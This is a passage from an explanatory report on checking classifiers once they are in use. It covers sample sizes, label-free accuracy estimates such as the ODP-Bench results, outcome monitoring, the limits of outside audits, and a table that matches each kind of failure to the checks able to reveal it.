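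The number of positive cases limits how much the test can show. If 2% of patients have a disease, a hospital needs about 5,000 patients to get 100 who have it. If the classifier finds 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds is still roughly 72% to 88%.

A hospital considering buying a classifier can run this test on its own past patients to find out whether the classifier works there. Testing on later patients from the hospital that supplied the training data is easier, but that hospital may still have the same scanners and practices.

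When accuracy drops at a new hospital, the cause may be different patients, different equipment or a different definition of the disease. Teams can narrow down the cause by comparing results within each scanner or disease stage and by asking doctors to relabel a sample. Good accuracy at the new hospital can also be misleading, because some shortcuts work at both hospitals, and if both use cost to represent illness, the new labels will contain the same error as the old ones.

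### Estimating accuracy without labels

After release, labels often arrive late or not at all, so researchers have tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone. One method uses labelled data to set a confidence cut-off so that the share of answers above it equals the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is 90% accurate on the labelled data, and 90% of its answers there have a confidence above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If only 80% of its answers on new data are above 0.7, its estimated accuracy on that data is 80%.

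In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of new data. They counted a method as effective if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with the true ranking. The table gives some of their results.

| New data | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Digitally corrupted photographs | 9 |
| Objects on unfamiliar backgrounds | 9 |
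| Tissue pictures from a new hospital | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 1 |
| Photographs of blond men | 0 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0 |

The last four rows include the three groups where a strong shortcut gives the wrong answer. A network that has learned to link blond hair with women can label a blond man "not blond" with high confidence, so methods based on confidence miss the error. When Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on subgroups without a strong shortcut, the methods no longer failed.

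A team could not avoid the problem by choosing the right method in advance. The only method that worked for waterbirds on land compares average confidence on the old and new data. The correlation between its estimates and the models' actual performance was 0.825 there but −0.752 on the chest X-rays, where it tended to rank the worse models higher.

One method had a correlation of −0.960 on waterbirds, and the reason seems partly separate from the shortcut. The method treats a change in the mix of answers as a sign of errors. About three-quarters of the ordinary pictures show landbirds, but this test group contains only waterbirds. A perfect model, which would label them all "waterbird", would therefore appear to make more errors than a model that wrongly called most of them landbirds.

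Label-free estimates could still help an operator detect a dirty lens or a faulty sensor, since those problems resemble the digital corruptions, but the estimates are poor at detecting a learned shortcut.

### Monitoring against later outcomes

The most direct check on a system in use is to compare its answers with what later happens. Few medical products have such evidence. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found that only three had been tested on whether they improved patients' health. That is a stricter standard than accuracy, since a correct alert does not help a patient if nobody acts on it or the doctor already knew.

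Monitoring is hardest for negative answers, because organisations usually investigate the cases a system flags. To estimate how many it misses, they also have to check a random sample of the rest. Suppose a system leaves 95,000 cases unflagged in a month, and staff check 1,000 of them and find five it should have flagged. The best estimate is 475 missed cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 150 to 1,100. Detecting a moderate rise from one month to the next requires a much larger sample.

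Some outcomes can't be observed, however large the sample. To check its refusals, a lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. It may accept the losses on small loans, but a court can't release defendants at random to test a risk score. Outcomes can also take years to arrive, and by then the operator may have replaced the classifier.

We have little evidence on how often ordinary monitoring misses failures. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. This figure is not a failure rate for classifiers. One person assembled the set, mostly from incidents with language models, and one type of failure in it counts as silent by definition. The paper's abstract refers to 50 real incidents, but according to the main text,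 some of the 50 are invented composites. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 69%. They were not a random sample, and the set cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

### What outside auditors can find

Many of these checks are impossible for an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the answers. A dataset audit requires the training data, and ShortcutProbe requires the network's internal features. UNMASK and SAIA need probabilities or scores, which a system that returns only "match" or "no match" does not provide.

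Without scores, an auditor learns much less from each altered input. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and changing a person's name lowers their score from 0.90 to 0.70. The auditor sees no effect because the answer stays the same, but the same drop would reverse the answer for someone who scored 0.60. The auditor therefore has to find inputs close to the threshold, which can take many queries, and the operator may limit queries or charge for them.

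Audits can also miss rare cues. If a cue appears in one input out of 10,000, an auditor who submits 3,000 random inputs has a 74% chance of never including it. Deliberately generating unusual inputs improves the odds only if the auditor guesses the right kind. The operator can also change the model or the threshold after the audit, so the result applies only to the version the auditor tested.

But Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-cost score by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses, without needing to know how the software calculated the scores. Someone with the full code but no health records could have confirmed that the score predicted costs accurately and found nothing wrong. Auditors who have to choose may therefore learn more from scores linked to independent outcomes than from the code. The training data would probably be more useful for finding an unknown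 shortcut in a set of pictures.

### Matching checks to causes of failure

The table assumes that each check has enough cases to detect the problem.

| Cause of failure | Checks that can reveal it | Checks that cannot, or often do not |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that fit none of the categories | Tests with foreign inputs; human review of a sample of live inputs | Held-out test; dataset audit; results by known subgroup |
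| Shortcut linked to a recorded attribute | Dataset audit; results by that attribute; altered inputs | Average accuracy; label-free estimates |
| Shortcut that nobody recorded | Search for subgroups; altered inputs; expert review of mistakes; external validation where the cue differs | Dataset audit; results by known subgroup |
| Shortcut that also works in new places | Altered inputs; results within groups that share the cue | Average accuracy in external validation |
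| Several rules that fit the data equally well | Training several copies and comparing them on stress tests | Held-out test of a single copy |
| High error rate in a small known group | Results for that group | Average accuracy; a validation set with a few cases from the group |
| Bias that appears at one threshold | Error rates by group at the threshold in use | AUC; accuracy of the top match |
| Change in the inputs after release | Recent labelled cases; monitoring of outcomes; label-free estimates for simple corruption | Any test on old data alone |
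| Wrong labels or a poor proxy label | Comparison with an independent measure of the thing of interest | Held-out test, results by subgroup and external validation, if they use the same kind of label |
| Outcomes recorded only for some people | Random checks of cases that the system did not flag | Monitoring of flagged cases |
| Wrong formula in the software | Recalculating some scores by hand | Checking that the output has the right format |
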